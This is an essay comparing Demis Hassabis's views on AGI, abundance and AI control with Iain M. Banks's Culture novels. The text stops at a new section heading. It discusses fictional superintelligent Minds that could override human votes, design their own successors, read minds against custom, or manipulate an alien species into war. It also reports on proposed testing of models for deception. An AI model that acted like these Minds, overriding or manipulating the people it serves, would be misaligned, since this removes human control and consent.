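# Demis Hassabis on Iain M. Banks's Culture Novels as a Picture of a Good AI Future

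## What is the Culture, and how do people and machines live together in it?

The Culture is a fictional interstellar civilisation of humanoids and intelligent machines that has no money and almost no laws. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks invented it for a series of science fiction books. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, has said for years that these books give the best picture of a good world after human-level AI arrives.

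Hassabis reached master standard at chess at thirteen, helped design the video game *Theme Park* as a teenager and later took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, Google bought it four years later, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures. Banks (1954–2013) was a socialist who alternated between literary novels, published as Iain Banks, and science fiction, published as Iain M. Banks. He published nine Culture novels and one collection of stories between 1987 and 2012. The *Biography* on his official website describes the Culture as a left-wing utopia that mirrored his own beliefs.

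Hassabis uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. A superintelligence would be a machine far more intelligent than any human, and alignment is the task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people intend or value. The Culture has machines at both levels of intelligence and counts them as people. Its drones are small, independent machines of roughly human intelligence, and its Minds are superintelligences that run the ships and habitats.

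The novels show surprisingly little of ordinary life in the Culture. The writer Francis Spufford (2013) observed in *Iain M Banks’ Universe* that Banks often had to keep his utopia in the background so that he could tell darker stories. The fullest description of how the Culture works is Banks's essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), which his friend and fellow novelist Ken MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup for him.

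Banks writes that seven or eight humanoid species founded the Culture as a loose federation about nine thousand years ago, and that it now has some thirty trillion people. Earth's humans had no part in founding it, and the Culture's "humans" do not descend from us. The stories he had written by 1994 are set in our own galaxy between about 1300 and 2100 AD, so the Culture exists alongside Earth's history rather than in its future. Few of its people live on planets. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star and spin roughly once a day, which provides both gravity and a cycle of day and night. One Orbital can eventually hold perhaps 50 billion people.

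### Socialism within, anarchy without

Banks's argument that spacefarers would end up sharing things starts from how hard they would be to control. On a planet, a state or a corporation can surround a rebellious enclave and besiege it. A ship or a space habitat has to be nearly self-sufficient to keep its inhabitants alive, so they need their rulers much less. The rulers can still destroy it, since a hull in a vacuum is fragile, but then they lose whatever it produced. Banks adds that the rebels need to win only once, and that killing them creates more. He reckons that if the rulers execute a hundred rebels, there will be two or three hundred by the end of the day.

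Because of the hostile vacuum outside, people in a ship or habitat depend on each other and on their machines to survive. Banks thinks that generations of this would produce property and social relations quite unlike those on a planet. In the 1994 text, he summarizes the result as "socialism within, anarchy without", a phrase other writers quote in varying forms. He means socialism inside each ship or habitat and anarchy in the casual relationships between them.

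He concedes that the break from the old powers could have failed, and supposes that earlier attempts did. He does not consider that people who depend on shared air might end up obeying whoever controls it.

Banks's case for economic planning is separate from all this, and he calls it a personal conviction. In his view, a market works like evolution, trying everything and keeping what succeeds, but it cannot distinguish idle matter from conscious beings in prolonged pain. Intelligence can look ahead, choose its aims and work towards them. He is arguing for planning in general, not specifically for planning by machines, which he mentions mainly as a comparison. He thinks planners will one day outdo the market, just as engineers may soon duplicate, through machine sentience, what evolution took billions of years to produce. He insists that ordinary citizens must take a constant and decisive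 part in setting the goals and designing the plans, which he says real planned economies never allowed.

He does not address the best-known objection to central planning, Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices combine local knowledge no central planner could have. In the novels the Minds can presumably have that knowledge, so the fictional premise removes the problem.

By the time of the stories, the Culture has moved beyond even planning, and its economy hardly needs a name of its own. Everything is free. In a 2008 interview for *Socialist Review*, *In conversation with Patrick Ward*, Banks said that people there work as a hobby, because they enjoy it. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, so nobody, human or artificial, has to. Where a job needs intelligent supervision, people can adjust the amount, because they hate to feel useless nearly as much as they hate to feel exploited.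 In *Capturing space opera's moral high ground*, an interview with Andrew Liptak, MacLeod recalled telling Banks that this was communism in Marx's sense, a society of abundance without classes, money or a state. Banks came to agree, though MacLeod thinks Banks had worked it all out for himself.

### Long lives and good manners

Culture humans live for three and a half to four centuries, most of that time in bodies like those of people in their mid-twenties. They don't have to die after that, but most do, because they customarily see death as giving a life its shape. Others choose biological immortality, transfer their personalities into machines, or go into storage with instructions to wake them when something interesting happens.

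Genetic engineering lets the Culture's people switch off pain, release drugs from their own glands without side effects, and change sex over about a year by wanting to. Banks admits that this is partly wish fulfilment, but he argues that these abilities can also expose social problems. If a society treats one sex better than the other, people will drift towards the favoured sex, and the imbalance will make the unfairness visible. If most people choose to spend most of their time drugged, they will know that something is wrong with reality.

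The Culture has no legal code. Someone who behaves badly stops getting invited to parties and may find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the network. A murderer is offered treatment and is followed for life by a "slap-drone", a machine that makes sure they never kill again. Would-be emperors mostly settle for elaborate games. Those who insist on real power can leave, but they can't take Culture technology with them, and Culture agents watch where they go.

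The Culture conducts its politics through referendums. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every citizen has one vote. On local questions, everyone affected by the result may take part, including machines. Ships and habitats voted on the war against the Idirans, which is the background to the first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), and the minority that opposed the war declared itself neutral and split off. Machines usually carry out the results of votes. On an Orbital, the Hub does this, with humans taking turns as liaison officers. The Hub is the controlling AI at the centre of the ring, and is often a Mind.

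Guests on a starship have fewer decisions to vote on, but they may suggest a detour to watch a supernova, and Banks says that "even the most arrogant craft at least pretend to listen".

### Passengers, pets and parasites

A Mind is to its ship what a brain is to a body, and it needs no crew. Banks's essay therefore describes the status of the humans and drones aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He is describing life on starships, for drones as well as humans, so the phrase is not a judgment on the status of humans in general. Still, the Mind that runs an Orbital, called its Hub, handles transport, factories and maintenance for billions of people, and it is not obvious that it needs them any more than a ship's Mind needs its passengers.

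The literary scholar Katarzyna Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, finds the humans of *Excession* (1996) intellectually passive, with no effect on a world that AIs organise without consulting them. That novel is an extreme case because its main characters are Minds. In other novels, individual humans do decisive work, usually as agents outside the Culture. Even so, in a 2010 email interview, which Roberts (2014) published, Banks said that creativity matters a great deal in the Culture, but only at an amateur level. He said people make things because they enjoy it, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better.

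### Contact and Special Circumstances

Comfort satisfies every want of the Culture's citizens except the urge not to feel useless. Most of them satisfy that urge vicariously through Contact, the part of the Culture that finds, studies and sometimes interferes with other civilisations. Although Contact fills much of the series, it is small, and Banks says it is no more typical of the Culture than an army is of a peaceful state.

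Special Circumstances, the secret service within Contact, uses deception, mercenaries and sometimes violence for ends the Culture thinks good. The need for such work is close to the reason Banks invented the Culture. He told Roberts that he had a character for *Use of Weapons*, a gifted and damaged warrior called Zakalwe, and wanted him to fight for the good guys. So he invented a society "basically on the side of the angels" that would pay such a man to do its dirty but justified work.

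The Culture justifies its interventions with statistics. Its planners have to be able to prove, rather than just assert, that interfering generally does more good than harm. Banks told Ward, half-jokingly, that they can always prove a dirty trick was right "because they use statistics". The Culture does the calculations itself, and the people affected have not agreed to them. Some interventions still fail. In *Look to Windward* (2000), one sets off a civil war among the Chelgrians. When Roberts asked whether this showed the whole method to be flawed, Banks replied that nobody gets it right every time, and that the failure is added to the statistics and makes later interventions more cautious.

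### Why are the Minds kind?

The Minds are tolerant and protective towards their own citizens, and some would die for the people in their care. This requires an explanation, because the Minds have little need for those people.

In the essay, Banks allows that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers. He thinks it quite possible that they would agree to help, and adds in parentheses that their software "may be amenable to optimization in this regard". The essay comes no closer than this to discussing the problem of alignment. For nearly all of the Culture's history, its AIs have been designed by other AIs. Banks says they are designed to want to live, to experience and to understand, and to enjoy existing, but he does not list kindness to humans among these traits.

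Banks accepts that a machine could in principle fill the universe with copies of itself, but he argues that this would be boring. He thinks any self-respecting AI would want a varied universe with things left to discover. This argument works only if the machine already values being interested, because one that wanted only more copies would not find them dull. Banks grants that such machines occasionally appear, probably by accident, and trusts better-rounded minds to adjust their software and befriend them.

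Fetlińska picks out a more careful account of where the Minds' kindness comes from, in *Look to Windward*. Anyone building a mind greater than their own has an obvious interest in not building one that loathes them, and AIs take on something of the character of the civilisation that makes them. Various societies have tried to leave that inheritance out, and the resulting "perfect AIs" almost immediately Sublimed, Banks's word for leaving the material universe. The Minds stay and take an interest because they still carry something of their makers. The account doesn't explain how anybody passed the kindness on, tested it, or kept it intact through thousands of years in which machines designed their own successors.

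Fetlińska's own answer is that Minds and humans are alike in the ways that matter. Both have emotions, depend on bodies, use language and love stories. One ship in *Excession* says it grew fascinated with its passengers because it had a duty to talk to them. This likeness explains quite well why the two sorts of people get along, but not why superintelligences should have human-like feelings in the first place. Those feelings also include contempt, as with a drone in the same book that never could stand "the squidgy great slow lumps".

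From day to day, the Minds seem to keep one another in line mostly through social pressure. They could read human thoughts, but they consider doing so the worst kind of bad manners. One ship, the *Grey Area*, does it anyway, and the others shun it and call it Meatfucker. In *Excession*, a group of Minds manipulates a cruel alien species into attacking, to create a pretext for war. Banks says in the essay that a small number of AIs turn out with personality problems and can choose redesign, a smaller role or exile. This remedy depends on most of the other Minds having turned out well.

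Banks never worked out the Culture's early history, when all this would have had to be settled. He told Roberts that arguments about what AIs would be like were probably still worth having but "essentially premature", and he hoped that people might one day build machines "smarter and more decent than we are". He told Ward in 2008 that one reason he had not made the Culture our future was that he was not confident our species could become so benign, at least without altering whatever genes might predispose it to racism and sexism. He ended that interview predicting that we would get to something like the Culture eventually, but two years later he told Roberts that if he were a betting man he would side with the cynics.

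## What has Hassabis said about the novels?

Hassabis's known remarks about Banks are short, mostly a sentence or two on his favourite books or his own history. In the earliest, a Twitter post from 1 April 2018, he wrote that "Banks' Culture series is brilliant". He called *Consider Phlebas* one of his favourite books and said he had read it "back in the day when I was programming Theme Park". He added that the game's cheat code is "Horza", after the novel's main character. *Demis Hassabis*, Read This Twice's page of his book recommendations, reproduces the post.

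The post began "excited for this", and the copy on Books Recommended By's *Consider Phlebas* page ends with a link. He may have been excited about a television adaptation of the novel, which Amazon had announced that February but cancelled in 2020.

*Theme Park*, a game about building and running an amusement park, went on sale in 1994, the year Hassabis turned eighteen. He had started work as a games designer at sixteen, so he probably read the novel at sixteen or seventeen. People often misremember what they read as teenagers, but the cheat code supports his account because it was in the game long before anyone had a reason to ask which novels he liked.

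He uses the word "brilliant" freely, however. Ten weeks later he applied it to *Creativity, Inc.*, Ed Catmull's book about running Pixar, and in 2019 to a book about how DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess. In 2016 he had called Hermann Hesse's *The Glass Bead Game*, a novel about a future order of scholars devoted to an intricate intellectual game, "one of my favourite books of all-time". The 2018 post shows that he has long loved *Consider Phlebas*, but the post doesn't mention AI.

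### Asimov first, then Banks

He made that connection the following year, when the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him for the last episode of the first series of DeepMind's podcast. The company's page for the episode, *The Podcast* (DeepMind, 2019), is dated 17 September 2019. The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026) date the interview a year too late in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*.

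Fry asked Hassabis when he became convinced that AGI was possible. According to DeepMind's transcript, *Demis Hassabis*, he replied that he had had it in mind since his early teens and had probably read "way too much sci-fi". Among the "really formative" things, he named Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series first and then the Culture series, which he described as a space opera showing what things might be like "after humanity has built AI and co-exists with it". He spoke those words himself; the show notes don't mention Banks.

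The third book he named was Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which links a theorem about the limits of mathematics to drawings, fugues and the nature of consciousness. He was reading it while he wrote *Theme Park*, so he read Hofstadter and Banks in the same period of his life. He recalled discussing the limits of AI with the friends he made games with, when they were working around the clock.

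If Hassabis already had AGI in mind in his early teens, *Consider Phlebas* came too late to give him the idea, but it could still have given him a picture of where the idea might lead. Of the fiction he named, only Banks's is centrally about a society of people and AIs. The *Foundation* books are mainly about a mathematician's plan to shorten the dark age after a galactic empire falls. Asimov's robot stories deal much more directly with living alongside intelligent machines, and with built-in laws meant to keep those machines safe and obedient, but Hassabis told Fry that he hadn't really read those stories.

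His summary of the series also changes it slightly. Humans from Earth did not build the Culture, and Banks kept us out of it partly because he doubted that our species could become so benign. Some imprecision is fair in a spoken aside, but the change matters because it turns Banks's civilisation into our own future and leaves out his doubt that we could get there.

The sentence was part of Hassabis's answer to Fry's question about when he became convinced that AGI was possible, not a recommendation. He then said that hunter-gatherers could never have imagined Manhattan, or regular flights there from London, and that AGI might let people build things that seem equally incredible now.

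### "The best picture of a post-AGI future"

The stronger claim seems to date from 2023. Boucher and McAvan quote Hassabis as calling the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", and cite both the 2018 post and his appearance on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, on 11 July 2023. The phrase is not in the post, so it presumably comes from the podcast, though the wording is second-hand. Klein usually ends by asking his guest to recommend three books, and Hassabis reportedly included *Consider Phlebas*, which he offered as an optimistic picture.

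If that is where the phrase comes from, Hassabis was explaining why someone might enjoy a novel, at the end of a long conversation about AI and science. He may still have meant it, since people often state their hopes more plainly when discussing a favourite book than when discussing company plans. But the remark is weak evidence for any detailed theory of what he wants. Boucher and McAvan also list *The Player of Games* (1988), the second Culture novel, among the books he especially admires, although he didn't name it in the post or to Fry.

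The series came up again in April 2025, when he was a guest on Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger's podcast, *Possible*. The show notes, *Demis Hassabis on AI, game theory, multimodality, and the nature of creativity* (2025), include the Culture series in a list of things mentioned, but it isn't clear whether Hassabis or one of the hosts brought it up.

### Horza's war

*Consider Phlebas* is an odd book to recommend to someone who wants cheering up about AI. Its hero is fighting to defeat the Culture.

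Bora Horza Gobuchul is a Changer, one of a humanoid people who can alter their bodies to impersonate others. He works as a spy for the Idirans, huge three-legged warriors who are conquering other species in the name of their religion. Horza doesn't share their faith, and he recognises their cruelty. He sides with them because they are living creatures, whereas the Culture, as he sees it, has handed itself over to its machines. He thinks its people live comfortably but have given up running their own lives and become an evolutionary dead end. The Idirans, he believes, are brutal but still have a future of their own.

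The plot follows the hunt for a newly built Mind, which escapes an Idiran attack by hiding in tunnels under Schar's World, a dead planet that a vastly more powerful being keeps closed to both sides. Horza once lived there as one of a few caretakers, so the Idirans send him to capture the Mind. On the way he joins a crew of incompetent mercenaries, kills their captain and takes on his appearance. He also takes prisoner Perosteck Balveda, an agent of Special Circumstances who has been hunting him. Meanwhile the Culture evacuates and destroys an Orbital so that the Idirans can't use it.

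When Horza reaches the tunnels, he finds that Idiran soldiers got there first and murdered the other Changers, including a woman he had loved. The soldiers don't believe he is on their side. In the fighting that follows, they kill his new lover, who is carrying his child, and injure him so badly that he dies soon afterwards. Balveda, his enemy, kills the last of the soldiers and tries to save him, and the Culture gets its Mind back.

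Banks then adds appendices written as history. In one, the war lasts just over forty-eight years and kills 851.4 billion, including machines, yet counts as a small, short war by galactic standards. Balveda asks to be put into storage until the Culture can show statistically that the war was justified. The Culture wakes her more than four centuries later, and within months she chooses to die. The rescued Mind, by then running a Culture ship, has taken the name of Horza, who would have hated the tribute. An amusement park game also commemorates him.

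### What kind of optimism is this?

*Consider Phlebas* shows very little of daily life in the Culture, and much of what it does show comes from an enemy. The main exception is a handful of chapters about Fal 'Ngeestra, a young woman recovering from a climbing accident on an Orbital. She is one of a few dozen humans, among trillions, whose intuitions are good enough that the Minds want their advice. So it makes more sense to read Hassabis's "best picture" as praise for the whole series, as Boucher and McAvan do, and this novel as the one he read young and remembers best.

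Even so, Hassabis can hardly have missed the case against the Culture, since Horza, the hero, makes it. The teenage Hassabis named a cheat code after Horza. He may not have agreed with him, but he has known for more than thirty years the objection that many people would raise first to a world with superintelligence, that humans would no longer be in charge.

Banks discredits Horza more than he refutes him. The living creatures Horza fights for kill the people he loves, the machines' agent treats him better than his allies do, and a drone he is rude to throughout proves useful and brave. This shows that Horza chose bad allies, but he could still be right that the machines rule the Culture, even if they rule it kindly. The better reply to him is the vote on the war in Banks's later essay, after which the losing side was free to leave. The vote's significance depends on how well ordinary citizens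 can judge a war that Minds understand much better, and Fal's rare gift suggests that most of them can't judge it very well.

The Culture also chooses to fight. The Idirans don't threaten its survival, at least at first. It goes to war because their conquests would end Contact's good works, which its people need in order to feel that their pleasant lives are justified. An optimist about the Culture therefore has to accept that a rich, free and well-meaning society can still choose to enter a war that kills hundreds of billions.

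That position is coherent and close to Banks's own. Wanting to live in the Culture is a fair response to *Consider Phlebas*, but Hassabis would be misreading the novel if he concluded that abundance and clever machines had settled who makes the decisions.

The books may appeal to Hassabis for a simpler reason. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *A reread of Consider Phlebas* (2025) observes that the Culture's technology is so advanced that it makes problems obsolete. Hassabis similarly told Fry that climate change and other large problems need an exponential improvement in either human behaviour or technology. He saw little sign of such improvement in behaviour, so he wanted to bet on technology while still trying both. Banks was just as gloomy about human behaviour, but he suspected that we might have to change our own nature first.

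### What he has left out

Hassabis did not discuss the power of the Minds, the methods of Special Circumstances or Banks's socialism in the 2018 post or the interview with Fry, and the sentence that Boucher and McAvan quote doesn't touch on them either. No such remark turned up elsewhere, but he gives many interviews and may well have made one.

He probably knows about them, since Balveda works for Special Circumstances and Horza complains about the machines from the start. Banks's politics are easier to overlook in this novel, where the absence of money in the Culture is mostly background. Hassabis came nearest to that subject with Fry when he said that society must decide how AI is used and make sure its benefits reach different people fairly. Supporters of almost any political party could agree with that, but Banks wanted a world in which nobody owned the machines.

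In the same interview, Hassabis described AI in terms that don't all fit the Minds. He said that humanity "co-exists" with AI in the Culture, but moments later he called AGI "this amazing tool". When the conversation turned to safety, he spoke of making sure that such systems "do exactly what we want". A Mind is a citizen with its own plans, and it does what its passengers want only when it sees no good reason not to.

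## How close is the future Hassabis describes to the Culture?

The future Hassabis describes is most like the Culture in what people would have, since he expects abundance, good health and space travel. It differs most in how people would live with the machines that provide these things, because he wants people to stay in charge of AI and the first human-level systems to be tools.

Hassabis made most of the forecasts below while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He stepped down in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, and is now DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, he said that AGI was "close at hand" and that leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on its broader development.

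| | The Culture | What Hassabis has said |
|---|---|---|
| Material plenty | Everything is free | Almost free energy, leading to "radical abundance" |
| Disease | People live 350 to 400 years in youthful bodies | AI may help cure all diseases and lengthen lives |
| Space travel | Most people live on Orbitals, and ships cross the galaxy | Asteroid mining, then travel to the stars |
| Economic system | No money | Something new, perhaps with a basic provision for everyone |
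| Work and meaning | Work is a hobby, and Contact makes people feel useful | Better jobs at first, then a question for new philosophers |
| Large decisions | Citizens vote, and Minds usually carry out the result | Governments, labs and the public decide, and people control the AI |
| Moral standing of machines | Drones and Minds are persons | Tools first, with a later decision about conscious machines |
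| Who owns the machines | Nobody owns a drone or a Mind | Companies do, though he would have preferred a shared research project |

### Free energy, then asteroids

Hassabis gave one of his fullest accounts of abundance in an April 2025 TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). Asked for the best case, he described a world of "maximum human flourishing, traveling the stars", ten or more years away, in which AI might have cured every disease.

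Hassabis argued that if AI helps scientists develop fusion, better batteries and new superconductors, energy should cost almost nothing. Countries could then afford to desalinate seawater, which would end water shortages. They could also split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen to make rocket fuel. Cheap spaceflight would let people mine asteroids, and resources would no longer limit what humanity can do. He acknowledged that the mining infrastructure would take decades to build.

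Fuel is only a small part of what a rocket launch costs today, so cheap energy would not open up space by itself. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from that July, Hassabis combines cheap energy with Elon Musk's reusable rockets and imagines something like a bus service to space.

Hassabis has given different dates for when humans will start exploring the galaxy. Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, quotes him telling WIRED that people would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", starting in 2030. In February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) to expect a new renaissance of discovery in ten to fifteen years, with exploration of the galaxy to follow. The nearest star after the Sun is more than four light years away. Banks's ships cross such distances by travelling faster than light, which known physics does not allow,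 so a start in 2030 could only mean first steps within our own solar system.

Banks and Hassabis also differ on the role of space. In Banks's essay, moving to space frees people from their rulers. Hassabis mostly treats it as a source of materials and a place to explore. Nothing in his account would stop a company from owning an asteroid mine as it would own a mine on Earth.

### Who would get it?

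Perrigo made much the same objection, pointing out that somebody would grow rich from the asteroids and that land would still be finite. Hassabis replied that ending scarcity would help a great deal because it is a major cause of conflict and inequality. But he said that some people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with them. He admitted that he had not spent much time on the question.

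Perrigo then asked about democracy. Citizens won it largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state, and AGI might take away both powers. Hassabis said we might have to evolve towards something better than democracy, but he didn't know what.

The same objection applies to the Culture, since it is hard to imagine a strike or an uprising that could worry a Mind. Banks's citizens are secure without any bargaining power because he made the machines decent, but Hassabis cannot assume that real AI systems will be.

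By 2026 Hassabis had become more definite about economics. In a talk at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that a post-scarcity world must need a new type of economic system, probably none of those we have tried, because people designed them all for scarcity. He added that it would be wrong for only a few people, companies or nations to benefit. This is compatible with Banks's answer, moneyless communism amid plenty, which nobody has tried. But Hassabis has never endorsed it, and his concrete suggestions are much more modest.

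One of his ideas, which he raised on the Lex Fridman Podcast, is a "universal basic provision", perhaps in the form of services. People who wanted more would still have to earn it with rare skills. Another involves Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he runs. At Stanford he said he hoped it would make money by curing diseases that affect richer countries, and could then find cures for poorer ones without needing a return. He called this the capitalist engine working for good. Both ideas could help enormous numbers of people, but they leave some people much richer than others, and the owners of the machines would probably be among the richest.

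He also told his Stanford audience that this would be the first "non-zero-sum world" in human history. That is an overstatement, because trade and economic growth already make many people better off at once. Even abundance would leave some things scarce, as Banks knew. In *Look to Windward*, so many people want seats at one concert that they trade favours for tickets and more or less reinvent money.

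### Tools or citizens?

A student at Stanford asked Hassabis what he would not want AI to touch. He recommended that people build the first systems as intelligent tools, which he thought would be hard enough. They could then use those tools, along with neuroscience and philosophy, to define consciousness rigorously and test machines against that definition. He thought society should wait until then to decide whether or not to cross what he called the "second Rubicon" and make entities that at least seem conscious to us.

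Hassabis's proposal to keep AGI as a tool depends on his belief that a system can be intelligent without being conscious. The Culture, by contrast, counts even a drone as a person. If he is wrong about consciousness, his tools would be something like drones without rights, and society would have crossed the second Rubicon before deciding whether to do so.

It might also be hard to tell whether a machine is conscious. Hassabis told Fridman that we believe other people are conscious because they behave as we do and are made of the same stuff. With a machine, we would have only its behaviour to go on. He speculated that people might one day connect their brains to AI systems and feel what it is like to compute on silicon. He doesn't think today's systems are conscious, but accepts that others disagree.

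Hassabis may not want AI to remain a tool for ever. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), he says scientists should think of it as a tool for the next decade or so, after which it may become more like a collaborator. This is the closest he comes to the Culture, though a collaborator is still far from a Mind.

### Who decides, and who owns the machines?

The Minds are citizens, so nobody owns them, whereas Google owns the systems that Hassabis's teams have built. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that if he had a magic wand, he would have had researchers build AGI in something like CERN, the physics laboratory that European states fund together. The best scientists would have criticised one another's ideas and tried to understand each step. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program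 for predicting protein structures, could have helped to cure diseases.

Then chatbots worked unexpectedly well, and AI became a race between companies and also between the United States and China. Hassabis compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each would be better off if all took more care, but a lab that takes extra time over safety falls behind one that doesn't.

Google's ownership of DeepMind has already mattered. When Google bought the lab in 2014, it agreed not to put the lab's technology to military use. Perrigo notes that the pledge is gone and that Google now sells its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the American and Israeli militaries. Hassabis denied that he had compromised. He said the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take the survival of democratic values for granted. His reasons may be good, but neither he nor the AI could have held Google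 to the promise alone. In Banks's novels, by contrast, the ships and habitats that opposed the Idiran war left the Culture. Google has also been generous, backing Hassabis when he gave away AlphaFold's predictions for some 200 million proteins.

At Stanford, Hassabis promised to say more about regulation later in the year. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published on 14 July 2026, proposed that the United States set up a standards body for the most capable models, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. If things became serious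 enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

Hassabis wanted his proposed U.S.-led AI watchdog to be running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a week later that several technology executives had endorsed the idea, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Other countries may be harder to persuade. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that China had called for a global organisation open to every country, and questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval. Hassabis hopes the American body will lead to shared international standards, but in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he says that rules on AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that agreement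 is getting harder.

The Culture, by contrast, has no regulators and almost no laws. But Hassabis is planning for the next few years, while Banks was describing a society thousands of years old, so somebody could consistently want a strict regulator now and the Culture later. They differ more deeply over control of AI. In his essay, Hassabis treats self-improving AI as a danger that will need robust safeguards, while the Culture lets its AIs design their own successors.

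### Ziller's complaint

The best-known complaint about life in the Culture comes from Mahrai Ziller, the composer whose concert causes the scramble for tickets in *Look to Windward*. He is a Chelgrian living in exile on a Culture Orbital. Its citizens go rafting on lava, some without a backup of their minds, so an accident would kill them for good. Ziller says scornfully that these people have built a paradise and removed every danger from it, and that their lives are now so hollow that they must invent imitations of the terrors their ancestors struggled to escape.

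He has a personal reason to worry, because the Orbital's Hub could write music just like his. When he asks what the point of composing is, the Hub tells him to think like a mountain climber. Climbers may struggle for days to reach a summit and find people there who flew up for a picnic. The climbers could have flown too, but they wanted to climb.

Hassabis gives a very similar answer. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, recorded at Davos in January 2026, Kantrowitz asked him whether workers would end up like the demoralised champions his programs had beaten. Hassabis replied that computers have been better than the best humans at chess since the 1990s, yet chess is more popular than ever, and people want to watch Magnus Carlsen, not two machines. He said the world's best Go player was about fifteen when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and became the strongest player yet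 by learning from what AlphaGo had discovered. He added that people still love the Olympic 100 metres, although cars are much faster than Usain Bolt.

This is a good answer to Ziller's fear for his music, because people care who made a thing and how hard it was to make, even when a machine can make a better one.

It is a weaker answer to the charge of hollowness. Hassabis went on to say that people already do many things for reasons other than money, such as art, extreme sports and polar exploration. Ziller is laughing at pursuits like the last two. In the novel, Ziller's friend Kabe, an alien ambassador, gives a better reply when he says that Ziller might as well criticise somebody for owning both an umbrella and a shower, since what matters is being able to choose. That defends the lava rafters against the charge of foolishness, but they could still be bored.

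Chess is also a special case, because nobody depended on Garry Kasparov winning. Much other work matters to the people who do it because someone else needs the result. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he gets much of his own sense of purpose from science. A scientist who expects a machine to find a cure first loses this reason for working, while a sprinter's reasons for racing don't depend on being faster than a car.

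Banks seems to have shared the doubt. Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, is one of the best game players in the Culture, and he is so tired of winning that he lets himself be drawn into cheating. He regains his enthusiasm only when Contact sends him to a cruel empire where a game decides who rules. Hassabis told Fridman that there is "nothing more satisfying" than mastering something you couldn't do before, but mastery is no longer enough for Gurgeh.

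Hassabis could draw a stronger reply from a remark he made about jobs in the WIRED interview that Burleigh quotes. He said that nobody would want a robot nurse, because human empathy is part of the care. If patients want a nurse partly because the nurse is human, a cleverer machine cannot make that nurse useless. The same could be true of friends, parents and some teachers, but probably not of battery designers.

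Hassabis doesn't claim to have settled the matter. He said at Stanford that meaning and purpose would be an even harder question than economics, and he has been calling for great new philosophers since at least 2025. In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute to publish essays on what AGI will mean for humanity. Hassabis and two colleagues wrote the introduction. One of the first essays, *Principles for a New Utopianism*, by the philosopher Stephen Cave (2026), argues that avoiding disaster is not enough and that we also need visions of utopia, pursued with humility after the failures of the twentieth century. So Hassabis has begun to get the help he asked for, but he has not yet given his own answer to people who want to be needed.

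### Minds that are already kind

Most of what makes the Culture pleasant depends on the character of its Minds. They could ignore a vote or stop feeding an Orbital, but they don't because Banks made them kind before the stories begin. Hassabis has to start before anyone has made AI kind in this way. At Stanford he said that progress in AI was running ahead of our understanding of it, and that leading scientists would not even agree on a short list of the checks we need. In July he wrote that the field could manage the technical risks if it gave itself enough time, but that it was not doing so.

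Banks could leave research on the risks of AI out of his novels, but Hassabis told Fridman that this research needed perhaps ten times the effort it was getting. Hassabis refuses to put a number on the chance of catastrophe, though he said it was not zero and probably not negligible.

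## How have critics read technology leaders' liking for the Culture?

Critics have had very little evidence to work with. In June 2018 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, described himself on Twitter as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told GeekWire the same year that the Culture series was one of his absolute favourites and that he found its utopian element very attractive. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, picked *The Player of Games* for his book club in 2015. Constance Grady (2025) collected these examples in a Vox article, *The tech billionaires are missing the point of their favorite sci-fi series*.

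Technology leaders' tributes to the Culture novels are more conspicuous than their remarks about them. Musk named SpaceX's floating rocket-landing platforms after Banks's starships, and Bezos has tried twice to adapt the novels for television. The Economist's *To understand the tech lords, look to their libraries* reported in 2019 that DeepMind had a meeting room named after Banks.

Hassabis barely appears in this criticism. Most of it concerns Musk alone, or Musk and one or two other billionaires. The only published criticism that discusses Hassabis's liking for Banks seems to be a few lines in Boucher and McAvan's introduction. Reviewers of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about DeepMind, have raised doubts about Hassabis's ambitions and about attempts to govern AI. Critics have mostly not addressed whether the complaints about Banks's other admirers also apply to him.

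### How can a billionaire love a world without money?

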